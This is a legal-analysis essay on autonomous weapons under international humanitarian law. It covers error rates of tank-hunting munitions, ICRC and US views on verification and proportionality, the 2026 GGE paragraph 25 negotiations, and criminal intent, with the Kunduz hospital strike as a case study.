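Like the strike on the water plant, the attack on the market is a grave violation but not an unintended engagement, because the commander meant to hit civilians. An armed force that counted only unintended engagements would record this attack as a success for the weapon. The count helps in judging the weapon's reliability, but it does not measure whether the people using the weapon respect the law.

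The Kunduz attack shows that some rules can be broken unintentionally. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in northern Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. Its crew had been looking for a nearby building that Taliban fighters were thought to hold. US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that nobody involved knew they were attacking a hospital, but that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Such violations are not necessarily crimes.

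Friendly fire is usually lawful for a different reason. The Protocol's definition of an attack covers only violence against the adversary, and the rules on distinction protect civilians and people who are out of the fight. The crew of an allied warplane on a combat mission are neither adversaries nor civilians. Shooting them down may seriously harm the alliance and breach military orders, but it usually breaks no rule of IHL.

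Friendly fire may also endanger civilians nearby, and the law still protects them from falling wreckage, whichever side's aircraft it came from. The legal position can also change completely with the target, even if the weapon behaves the same way. If the Patriot's computer had made the same error about an airliner, investigators would have had to ask whether the crew had done everything feasible to verify the target.

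A strike after a ceasefire is harder to classify. Enemy soldiers do not become civilians when a ceasefire begins, so an accidental strike on them does not violate the principle of distinction unless they have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight. Rule 64 of the ICRC's study of customary law prohibits agreeing to a ceasefire with the intention of attacking an enemy who relies on it. An accidental strike does not break this rule, though it may still breach the ceasefire agreement. If the commander learns of the ceasefire and can recall the munition but chooses not to, the strike is no longer unintended.

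### When a mistake is reasonable

The legal standard for honest mistakes is the Rendulic rule, under which lawyers judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them. In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's troops laid waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated. He believed Soviet forces were about to pursue them, but no pursuit came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge, though not on others, because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could have justified his decision.

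Suppose surveillance shows soldiers carrying rockets into a warehouse for three days. On the fourth night they remove the rockets through an undetected tunnel, and a family moves in. An attack the next morning kills the family. This is an unintended engagement under the directive, but it may be lawful under IHL because the attackers had good grounds for believing the warehouse was a military objective.

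The rule does not protect careless attackers. The ICRC stresses that attackers must do everything feasible to gather up-to-date information until the launch and, where they can, during the attack. According to its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, commanders should seek more information even if they have only slight doubt about a target. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts at their workshop emphasised that a commander's mistake is not necessarily a violation of IHL. They warned against bringing criminal-law tests of knowledge and intention into rules written for the conduct of hostilities. Others thought clarifying those tests would help users of autonomous weapons know how much control they must exercise.

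An autonomous weapon complicates this defence. A soldier who mistakes a farmer's lorry for a tank has a false belief, but when a weapon makes the same mistake, there may be no person who holds one. The commander may never have seen the lorry but knew from the test results that the weapon would sometimes mistake lorries for tanks, and so cannot plausibly claim to be surprised by the error.

The defence still applies to mistakes about the weapon or its surroundings. For example, dust might disrupt the sensors in a way competent testers had no reason to expect, or the commander might have had reliable reports that a road was closed to civilian traffic. But the commander must have tried to find out. Workshop participants thought users should know, among other things, what kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike, which conditions affect its performance, and how likely it is to malfunction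 or misidentify a target. A commander who never asked about the error rate would struggle to show that the resulting mistake was reasonable.

### One error rate in two places

In a hypothetical example, a commander has a group of small munitions that search for tanks. They detect 90 per cent of the tanks they examine and mistake 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. The commander could send them over a rural district or over a suburb. Each contains 40 enemy tanks, but the suburb has ten times as much civilian traffic.

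| | Rural district | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | 40 | 40 |
| Civilian vehicles | 400 | 4,000 |
| Expected strikes on tanks | 36 | 36 |
| Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | 4 | 40 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | About 53% |

The commander's intent and the weapon's error rate are the same in both places. If the weapon detects a share *d* of *T* tanks and wrongly selects a share *f* of *C* civilian vehicles, the proportion of wrong strikes is *fC* / (*dT* + *fC*). With these munitions, half the strikes are wrong when there are 90 civilian vehicles for every tank.

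The table assumes that the munitions examine each vehicle once. If they circle for hours, they may examine the same car many times. With ten examinations of each vehicle, and an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, a civilian vehicle's risk of being struck rises to almost 10 per cent. The munitions would then strike about 38 civilian vehicles in the rural district and practically all 40 tanks, so nearly half the strikes would be wrong even there. Real errors are seldom independent, because a lorry that looks like a tank once will probably look like one again, so the true number of civilian vehicles struck would lie between 4 and 38. Repeated examination still increases the risk to civilians, which is a reason for short time limits even if nothing on the ground changes.

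The people who program the munitions could also give them a stricter target profile. Suppose this cuts detection to 70 per cent of tanks but reduces the error rate to one civilian vehicle in 1,000. In the suburb the munitions would then strike 28 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles, so only one strike in eight would be wrong. The commander would forgo strikes on eight tanks to spare 36 civilian vehicles.

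Every strike on a civilian vehicle in this example is an unintended engagement, although no munition has malfunctioned. The weapon's designers alone therefore cannot meet the Pentagon's aim of reducing such strikes to "acceptable levels", because the number of strikes depends heavily on where, when and for how long a commander uses the weapon. Neither the directive's glossary nor IHL gives a figure for an acceptable level. Bruun and colleagues found no legal threshold for accuracy in recognising targets and no maximum failure rate for a weapon.

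### Errors that a commander foresees but does not want

The commander in the example does not want to hit civilian vehicles but expects to hit about four in the rural district. Lawyers disagree about how the law treats those four.

Wood imagines anti-tank weapons operating where civilians use heavy construction vehicles, some of which the weapons may attack. He would weigh these attacks as incidental harm. He thinks the use of the weapons could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. If each civilian vehicle carries two people, the commander must expect about eight deaths in the rural district and 80 in the suburb, in return for destroying 36 tanks. Schmitt and Thurnher's suggested value of one civilian life per tank would allow the attack in the rural district but not the one in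 the suburb.

Armies already accept known error rates. Gunners know roughly how many of their shells will miss, and that does not make artillery unlawful. It would also be strange to prohibit munitions expected to kill eight civilians if the only alternative were a lawful bombardment that would kill 30.

The ICRC takes a much stricter view. The reasoning in its troop-carrier example would prohibit the attack on the rural district as well as the one on the suburb, however valuable the tanks were, because an indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if its military advantage outweighs the harm. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate the weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to firing blind.

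Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the attack. Wood counts only the attack that the commander directs at the tanks, while the ICRC counts each strike as an attack. On the ICRC's view, a strike on a family car has no military advantage of its own to weigh against the deaths. The ICRC makes an allowance for connected strikes on one air-defence system, but this would not apply to the car because it is not part of any such system.

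The comparison with artillery also supports Wood less than it first appears to. A stray shell usually lands near its target, so the gunners can check who lives there, but the munition may steer itself into a car several kilometres from the nearest tank. His command-centre example does not support him either, because every mistake in it happened inside one military objective.

The ICRC's test also has a weakness, because it is unclear when a user could "reasonably" expect an error. If the munitions misidentified only one civilian vehicle in 100,000 as a target, the expected number of wrong strikes in the rural district would be 0.004. Few lawyers would call that attack indiscriminate, so some risk must be tolerable even under a strict reading, but the ICRC does not put a number on it.

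Courts have rarely had to consider foreseen errors, but one case involved rockets well known to be inaccurate. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, partly for rocket attacks on Zagreb in May 1995. His forces fired the unguided rockets from a range at which they scattered so widely that the judges considered them incapable of hitting specific targets. The judges did not accept the possible presence of military targets in the city as an excuse. The case supports treating a high, known error rate in a populated area as more than a matter of incidental harm. It is less useful for the rural district, where nine strikes in ten would hit a tank.

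Experts at the Stockholm workshop largely agreed that a weapon which "targets everything that moves" would be unlawful by its nature. The attack on the suburb would have nearly the same result, since more than half of the strikes would hit civilians, and it would be very hard to defend under either approach. The attack on the rural district is disputed. The Protocol's text does not clearly prohibit it, or clearly allow a commander to treat harm to cars far from any tank as incidental.

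The duty to take precautions applies on both views, and it may settle many real cases without a choice between them. The commander must do whatever is feasible to reduce expected errors, even if four wrong strikes would not be excessive. A stricter target profile, a smaller search area, or a video link that lets a person reject a target might be enough. The ICRC adds that safeguards built into the weapon do not fulfil this duty by themselves. If only 100 civilian vehicles use the district's roads after dark, waiting until night would cut the expected number of wrong strikes from four to one. A commander who attacked at noon anyway would need a good military reason, such as evidence that the tanks were about to leave.

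## How specific the human decision must be

Suppose a commander orders tank-hunting munitions to destroy any tank in a stretch of farmland during the next six hours, and waits for darkness before launching them, which reduces the risk to civilians. The commander has chosen a type of target, a place and a period, but does not know which tanks the munitions will hit. Nobody will have looked at a particular tank before a munition hits it. The law makes people responsible for judging attacks, so it matters whether this one decision can count as a judgement about every strike that follows.

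*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), which discusses eleven principles that the GGE had adopted, gives a qualified yes. It returns to the 2019 US paper's three scenarios, which differ in what a person knows and intends when activating a weapon. The tank order fits the scenario in which the weapon selects and engages specific targets that the commander did not know of when it was activated.

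For weapons used in this way, the United States describes two ways to comply with the principle of distinction. The commander can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective. Or the commander can intend all potential targets of a lawful kind to be the object of the attack, provided the weapon is reliable enough to direct its force at them. The US example is an active protection system, which shoots down projectiles heading for the vehicle it protects. The crew cannot know which projectile will come next, but intends to stop them all.

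For a system that intercepts incoming rockets, it seems adequate for the commander to intend to attack a category of target, because an incoming rocket will not turn out to be a civilian object and its status will not change in flight. Tanks are nearly as safe a category. Trucks carrying military supplies are not, because a sensor can detect the truck but usually not whom the supplies are for.

The United States adds that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander should consider who is likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it selects targets and how many military objectives it may find there. When assessing military advantage, the United States includes benefits that no single strike produces, such as diverting the enemy's resources or making its forces take another route. Munitions circling over a road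 could therefore have military value even if they never attacked anything. The ICRC would count much less, because it generally requires a separate advantage from each strike.

### Duties that depend on the moment

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, classify the target under the law, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one classified. Sari calls the last part individuation.

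The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, illustrates the difficulty with a mobile rocket launcher. A commander can decide in advance that such launchers are military objectives, but that does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari finds support in article 57's reference to "the objectives to be attacked" and in national manuals such as the US manual, which calls for confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target.

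In ordinary NATO targeting, people carry out these steps in stages. Staff study a possible target, test the intelligence about it and validate the target as lawful. Immediately before the strike, the people carrying it out must positively identify the target as the one that staff validated. With the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, people classify hostile radars as lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and decide how close a match must be. The munition carries out the remaining steps. Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb has a mode that automates more of the process by matching its camera images against learned features of a type of target, which serve as proxies for the legally relevant facts.

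On this analysis, when the munitions took off, the commander who gave the tank order had not yet completed the duty to verify the targets. The assessment of incidental harm was also incomplete, because it depends on what is next to each tank when the munition arrives. Article 57 also requires an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one expected to endanger civilians least. A pilot who needed to destroy only one of two tanks would attack the one in a field rather than the one outside a clinic, but a munition that dives on the first match does not compare the two.

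The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends most directly on new information. The Harpy has a simple version of this safeguard because it breaks off its attack if the radar stops emitting. But it would continue its dive if a school bus parked beside the antenna, because the bus would not change the signal.

### Assessing every possible strike in advance

The ICRC argues in its position paper (published in October 2025 and reissued with some updates in 2026) that people should complete all these assessments before activation. In support of this timing, it cites Amended Protocol II, the CCW's revised protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

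For the tank order, this means the commander has made the necessary judgement only if every object likely to set off a munition, anywhere in the farmland and at any time in the six hours, would be lawful to strike. The ICRC considers this possible only when tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings leave few outcomes that can happen. The commander must also understand how the sensors and the target profile work, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect them. Otherwise nobody can foresee the weapon's effects or limit them as the law requires.

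The ICRC doubts that commanders could foresee the effects of some weapons at all, including weapons whose functioning changes after launch through machine learning, and complex swarms, whose behaviour people could predict only as a range of probabilities. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Having only probabilities is not enough to support that conclusion, because gunners also know where their shells will fall only as a probability. A stronger argument is that a swarm may behave in ways that nobody considered when calculating the probabilities.

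Sari thinks the ICRC's approach fails on its own terms. He makes three objections:

- Matching sensor data to a profile is part of the verification that article 57 demands, so the ICRC cannot neatly separate technical tasks for machines from legal determinations for people.
- At activation there is not yet an individual target to verify.
- The ICRC itself insists that attackers keep gathering information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack begins at activation, the machine must be doing some of that gathering.

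Sari argues that no autonomous weapon could comply with the law if people had to complete every legal determination before launch. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, because it wants to prohibit only some of these weapons and restrict the others.

The ICRC has a better answer than Sari acknowledges. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, provided a person judges whether they do so well enough for the attack to be lawful. A commander can make that judgement conditionally, by concluding that anything these munitions would recognise as a tank in this area tonight would be lawful to attack. The munition then only checks whether an object matches. Sari would consider that check part of the legal duty and the ICRC would consider it technical, but both could allow the attack in an empty desert.

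The disagreement matters more in practice for trucks in a town. Sari's approach would let a machine verify them once its users could predict its performance well enough. The ICRC would still object, because it wants treaty limits on targets and places however good the software becomes.

If the law requires some assessment after launch, Sari sees three ways to handle it. The weapon could return the decision to a person, but he thinks this would slow it down so much that it defeated the purpose. It could make the assessment itself, though there is wide agreement that current systems cannot judge proportionality. Or it could break off the attack whenever a strike raised a question it was not equipped to handle. Such a munition would not strike a tank parked beside a barn, because damage to the barn would require a proportionality assessment. This resembles the programmed limit that Schmitt and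 Thurnher proposed, with the permitted civilian harm set at zero.

The United States rejects a requirement to determine the legality of each engagement. In a September 2026 debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026), its delegate agreed that people must make certain judgements in good faith, but denied that existing law requires a "specific determination of legal compliance" and doubted that one was always possible in practice.

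### What limits can replace

Limits on search time and area reduce the number of situations a commander has to foresee. A six-hour search of 100 square kilometres gives civilians 600 square-kilometre-hours in which to appear. A 20-minute search of ten square kilometres gives them just over three, about 1/180 as much. The shorter search can still go wrong, but the commander can examine the ground beforehand and has good reason to expect little will change.

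| Limit | Later judgement it can partly replace | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Whether the object is military | A civilian object looks the same, or a crew surrenders |
| Area | Whether civilians are nearby | Civilians enter after launch |
| Duration | Whether earlier information still holds | The facts change before time runs out |
| Number of strikes | Whether further strikes are still justified | An early strike is the wrong one |

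States have used such limits before. The 1907 Hague Convention on contact mines at sea prohibited drifting mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, partly on condition that each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The governments that accepted this exemption therefore tolerated a narrow form of targeting by category. A gunner may fire a shell carrying these submunitions at a group of armoured vehicles without assigning a vehicle to each submunition. But the submunitions search a small area for seconds, so they are a poor precedent for a six-hour patrol.

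A limit on the number of strikes makes the commander reassess the situation. Destroying the first three tanks may stop an enemy advance, and destroying a tenth may then be worth much less. In the 2026 debate, Türkiye opposed a proposed reference to the number of engagements, arguing that nobody could sensibly fix that number in advance for operations with several coordinated platforms. Stop Killer Robots could not see how an unlimited number could be lawful. Türkiye's objection has some merit for a ship's gun, whose crew cannot know how many missiles the enemy will fire. It is less convincing for munitions sent to look for tanks, since the commander decides how many to launch.

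A short time limit does not protect a soldier who surrenders one second before the strike. The ICRC points out that states disagree even on the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC warns that if a force attacked people with many autonomous weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury, the attack could amount to denying quarter, the crime of leaving no survivors.

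The ICRC would address this by banning autonomous weapons that target people, but that ban would not cover the tank order. The crew of a tank may climb out and stand beside it with their hands raised. The tank still matches the profile and is still a military objective, and the written rule on proportionality covers only harm to civilians. The commander could reduce the danger by attacking only while the tanks were advancing and firing, when their crews were unlikely to be outside. Beyond that, protecting the crew requires a sensor that recognises what they are doing or a person who can call off the strike. This case is a strong reason for the supervision and ability to intervene that the ICRC also asks for.

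Suppose a civilian bus with 30 passengers enters the area and stops behind one of the tanks. The tank remains a lawful target, but the expected harm to civilians is now much greater. A 20-minute search can fit between buses that run every two hours, but a six-hour search will almost certainly overlap with several. The commander may also be able to close the road or warn people to avoid it. None of this works well once families are fleeing and traffic no longer follows a timetable. The commander would then need to keep the munitions away from the road unless a person was watching.

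The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carried military personnel and then returned to civilian service. The bus is no longer a military objective, but its shape and engine heat have not changed. Shortening the weapon's search hardly helps, because a truck full of soldiers and a truck full of refugees may look identical from the first minute.

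A person who has followed one truck from a barracks can direct a weapon to that truck, but it is much harder to write a target profile for "trucks that soldiers are using". The case for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature is strongest when an object is military only because of how it is used. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained this restriction, but the draft before the GGE in August 2026 did not, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

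### When a signature or a boundary is enough

Those who argue that a commander's intent can be directed at a category of target rely on cases where mistakes are rare. The United States gave as examples the grounds of an enemy headquarters and signals that civilian equipment generally does not produce. The ICRC agrees that some signatures are much safer than others. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that looks for a military submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel. The ICRC would still limit where and for how long such a weapon operates.

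The more permissive view also draws on the reading, recorded in the SIPRI (2023) study by Bruun and colleagues, that a "specific military objective" can be a class of targets. On that reading, the tank order is directed at a specific objective, tanks, which answers the objection that the commander has aimed at nothing in particular. The separate duties to verify each target and weigh the harm around it still apply, so a distinctive signature is enough only when the results of both assessments are also predictable.

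*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack that shows what can happen when people choose an area instead of a specific target. About two years earlier, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the area chosen for such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

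If Ukrainian commanders knew that the field held only enemy soldiers who were still fighting, the attack was legally close to an artillery barrage on the same position. Kokhanovskyy's remark does not show what they knew or suggest that the drones could have spared a wounded man. The law protects a soldier who is out of the fight wherever he is, so confining the attack to the field could not by itself make every strike there lawful.

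The United States requires the area itself to be a military objective, so drawing a boundary on a map is not enough. A mountain pass that the enemy needs for its advance might qualify, but farmland does not become a military objective merely because tanks may cross it. Additional Protocol I also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. A commander therefore could not draw a boundary around a town with four barracks and set the munitions to attack whatever they detect inside it.

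### Paragraph 25 of the 2026 report

The same question arose when the GGE tried to define the weapons it was discussing. In September 2025 the United States submitted *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. As Sari quotes the paper, the decisive feature of these weapons is that, once activated, they can carry out "all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. The United States thought the definition should exclude missiles that lock on after launch, which an operator generally fires expecting them to find the target he or she intends to strike. Sari adds that the distinction fades if the operator lets the missile strike any member of a class of targets within a search area.

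States took up a similar distinction in the rolling text. On 5 March 2026 the draft gained an exclusion for attacks in which people choose the specific target or targets. By June the exclusion also covered a "group of targets". This wording resembles the US directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

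The result is in paragraph 25 of the report that the GGE adopted on 4 September (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). EJIL: Talk! quotes the paragraph's opening, which describes weapons and technological components operating together in a combination "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The combination must be able to do this with fatal results and without its human operator intervening.

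The GGE on LAWS used "can" in its December 2025 draft. Israel and Greece preferred "to identify, select and engage", which Israel thought linked the components more clearly to their functions. Norway, Canada and several others wanted to keep "can". According to a United Nations transcript produced by automatic speech recognition, the Chair explained before the group adopted the paragraph that the final wording, "is capable of", governs everything that follows it, and that a weapon's purpose or primary function does not matter. A manufacturer therefore could not take a munition outside paragraph 25 by advertising its autonomous search as a secondary mode.

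Sari, who also wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, warns that the emphasis on capability may cause a great deal of equipment to count as part of the system. In a network of sensors and weapons, this might include a radar that is merely able to contribute to an autonomous strike. States might then have to include the radar in a legal review of the weapon.

The exclusion in paragraph 25(a) depends on how people use a weapon, which does not fit easily with a test of capability. An anti-radar missile has the same capabilities whether its crew fires it at a radar they have identified or into an area where one may switch on, but only the area attack would fall within the characterisation. Tests and legal reviews take place before anybody has chosen a target, so at that stage the characterisation would presumably have to depend on the missile's capability.

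### The specific group of targets

On 31 August the Chair proposed narrowing the exclusion so that it would apply only if people had determined both the specific target and "the moment of engagement". Israel objected the next day, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate argued that who determines the target matters, not precisely when the weapon carries out that decision. Once people have determined the specific target, the delegate said, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human".

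Brazil, which had suggested adding a reference to the engagement, feared that states would exclude a weapon just because somebody had picked its target, even if the circumstances of the attack were entirely unknown. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances" in place of "moment", and the United States suggested the "timing" of the attack. Singapore replied that nobody can determine all the circumstances of an attack, since the weather may change or the enemy may react. It proposed that people take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil thought this too weak to meet its concern.

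The delegations disagreed about whether the extra condition would widen or narrow the definition. China feared that it would bring in many non-autonomous weapons, because some weapons wait for a target and their operators cannot know in advance when one will appear. Belgium feared that it would leave autonomous weapons out. China's reading seems correct, since each condition added to an exclusion makes the exclusion harder to satisfy and so keeps more weapons within the definition.

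Israel's argument is persuasive about distinction. If an officer has identified a particular tank, the missile does not have to determine whether it is military. The argument is weaker about proportionality and the duty to cancel, which may require further judgements after the officer has chosen the target. During a two-hour flight, the tank may drive into a village, where an attack that was lawful at launch could cause excessive harm.

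The word "group" was also ambiguous, because it could mean five tanks that somebody has seen or every tank in a district. Norway read it narrowly, so that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group because the tanks share a place and a time, even if nobody has singled each one out. Enemy soldiers scattered across a battlefield would not qualify merely because they are enemy combatants.

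The understanding that the Chair stated on 4 September is similar. In the United Nations transcript, he defines a specific group as one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If people specify only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the exclusion does not apply. He does not mention the moment or circumstances of an engagement when explaining the exclusion.

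The tank order therefore falls within paragraph 25, because the commander chose a category of target and left the munitions to find the individual tanks. If a scout had reported five tanks on the northern road and the commander had sent munitions after those five, the exclusion would apply. Limiting the order to a defined area would not turn the category into a group, at least on Norway's reading. If a sixth tank drove into the area after launch, it would not be part of the formation anyone had identified.

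The transcript of that meeting records no objection to the Chair's explanation, so the explanation has some weight as evidence of what the group meant. It is not binding law, however, and Türkiye said at the same meeting that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

A weapon is not unlawful just because the paragraph covers it, and IHL still binds an attacker whose attack falls outside it. The paragraph sorts attacks by how people chose the target, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous an attack is. It covers a 20-minute search for any tank in an empty desert but not a two-hour pursuit of five identified tanks, even if their road leads through a village.

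## Who answers when a weapon departs from what was intended

The Pentagon can class a strike as an unintended engagement without deciding whether anyone broke the law. A court trying a commander for a war crime must establish what that commander knew and intended. A claim against the commander's state depends on whether the state breached one of its obligations, and often requires no proof of anyone's intent. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that a state answers for any violation of IHL, while only certain serious violations are war crimes. A state may therefore be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty of a war crime.

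### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Suppose an officer launches a munition that attacks a column of refugees. He has direct intent if he wanted to attack them, and indirect intent if he had another aim but was practically certain that the munition would attack them. He is reckless if he saw a serious risk that their carts would match the target profile and launched anyway without good reason. He is negligent if he never noticed a risk that a careful officer would have noticed. Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, which roughly means foreseeing a harmful result and accepting it. Lawyers disagree about how far it differs from recklessness.

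Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, it is a war crime to "wilfully" make civilians the object of an attack that causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's 1987 commentary reads "wilfully" as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia has repeatedly taken the same view, as law professor Adil Haque points out in Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)*.

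The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a stricter mental requirement. An attacker must "intentionally" direct the attack against civilians, although the crime does not require a death. Article 30 adds a general requirement of intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, reports in Just Security's *Recklessness, War Crimes, and the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* that commentators and one of the court's chambers take this to mean near certainty. Most scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough for the ICC, though some still argue that *dolus eventualis* is.

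A reckless commander could therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. Haque argues that the tribunal's broader reading still stands because, under Article 10, the Statute's definitions do not limit other international law. National courts may go further than either treaty.

Both treaties also make it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, though the Rome Statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive. Neither treaty makes neglecting precautions a crime in itself, but a prosecutor can use a commander's failure to check a target as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians.

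### A commander who knows the error rate

The tank-hunting munitions in the earlier example mistake one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank. If the errors are independent, a commander who sends them over a district with 400 civilian vehicles has a 98 per cent chance of hitting at least one. At night, with 100 vehicles on the roads, the chance is 63 per cent. With ten vehicles, it is just under 10 per cent.

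A 98 per cent chance looks like the near certainty that the Rome Statute requires. A 63 per cent chance does not, but taking it could still be reckless. In its 2004 judgment on the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person is liable for ordering an act while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will be committed in carrying it out. Whether a commander who ran a 10 per cent risk was reckless would depend on how much the attack mattered and what alternatives were available.

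A commander who is almost certain that civilians will die has not necessarily attacked them. Bombing an arms factory may be lawful even if the pilot knows the night watchman will be killed. The American law professor Jens Ohlin relies on this point in Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) to argue that if recklessness counted as intent, every strike with foreseen civilian deaths would become the crime of attacking civilians, and prosecutors would never have to show that the deaths were excessive. He would prefer states to create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

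Haque replied in the comments that recklessness can apply more narrowly, to whether the people or things under attack are civilian. The pilot knows that the factory is a military target, whereas someone who shells a house without caring whether soldiers or a family live there takes a different kind of risk. This seems a good answer in principle to Ohlin's objection, although Ohlin still thought that the wording of the Rome Statute did not allow it.

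The distinction is harder to apply to the munitions. A munition that strikes a family's car has misidentified the car itself as the target, whereas the watchman was only beside the target. Yet the commander sent the munitions to attack tanks and may never have known that the car existed. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the commander was nearly certain that at least one attack would hit a civilian vehicle, and a prosecutor could argue that this near-certainty amounts to intent. If there is only one attack, directed at the tanks, as Wood holds, the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the civilian deaths would be excessive. Eight expected deaths weighed against 36 tanks would probably not meet that test, but 80 in the suburb might.

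A commander's guilt could thus depend on what counts as one attack, which is unsettled. The Rome Statute requires judges to resolve ambiguity in a crime's definition in favour of the accused, so an ICC prosecution of the commander in the rural district would be unlikely to succeed.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the commander knew the error rate. Bo and colleagues observe that users may assume a weapon's developers and testers acted in good faith. If the weapon's manual forbids its use near civilian traffic and the commander ignores that, the manual becomes evidence of knowledge. Automation bias helps the accused, because an operator who trusted the machine too much may never have become aware of the risk.

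An operator may also fail to stop an attack, for example by not pressing the abort button when she sees on video that a munition is turning towards a bus. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. But the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, and it remains disputed whether her inaction would be a crime before the ICC. The ability to intervene therefore protects civilians, but it does not guarantee that a person who fails to use it can be punished.

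### The Kunduz hospital

The US strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz shows how much depends on intent even when people make every decision. According to Ohlin's summary of the military report, after the gunship took evasive action because of ground fire, its targeting system pointed the crew to an empty field. They looked for their target building by eye and picked the hospital. Nobody at headquarters checked the hospital's coordinates against the list of protected sites.

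The crew had reasons to hesitate. They saw nine people behaving normally, and a sensor operator doubted that the scene matched the ground commander's description. The aircraft had recently refuelled, and the report found no immediate threat to the convoy it was supporting. The crew still fired 211 rounds. Hospital workers and MSF officials called and texted the US military to stop the attack, but the military took a considerable time to stop it.

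After interviewing more than 65 witnesses, investigators concluded that human error, equipment failure and fatigue had led the crew and the ground commander to believe they were attacking an insurgent site about 400 metres away. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) said the investigation had not found the breaches of the law to be a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts".

The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. Their superiors removed or suspended some from command, reprimanded others, and ordered counselling, retraining and reviews of three aircrew members' flight certification. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reported that none of the 16 would face criminal charges. The military made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and the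 Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It also began loading the list of protected sites into aircraft before take-off.

After the first findings in November 2015, MSF accused US forces of "gross negligence". When the full report appeared, MSF (2016) denied that an attack must be intentional to be a grave breach and called the punishments out of proportion to 42 deaths and the loss of the hospital. It again asked for an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. Gross negligence alone would not meet the test in either treaty, but MSF was right that a lack of intent to hit a hospital does not rule out a grave breach under the Protocol, where recklessness can be enough. Because the Protocol does not bind the United States, the country's critics had to rely on customary law or US law.

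Sarah Knuckey, Anjli Parrin and Keerthana Nimmala objected in Just Security's *US Government Concludes no "War Crimes" in Kunduz Strike* that the 120-page report never analysed recklessness. It used the term "war crime" only once, in a reference to a UN report. Haque added that US military law treats some killings as murder if they result from an inherently dangerous act showing wanton disregard for life, and some negligent killings as manslaughter. Because the crew had voiced doubts, he found it hard to deny that they were aware of a substantial risk. He acknowledged that on one view of recklessness a prosecutor must also show that the crew did not care whether the people below were civilians.

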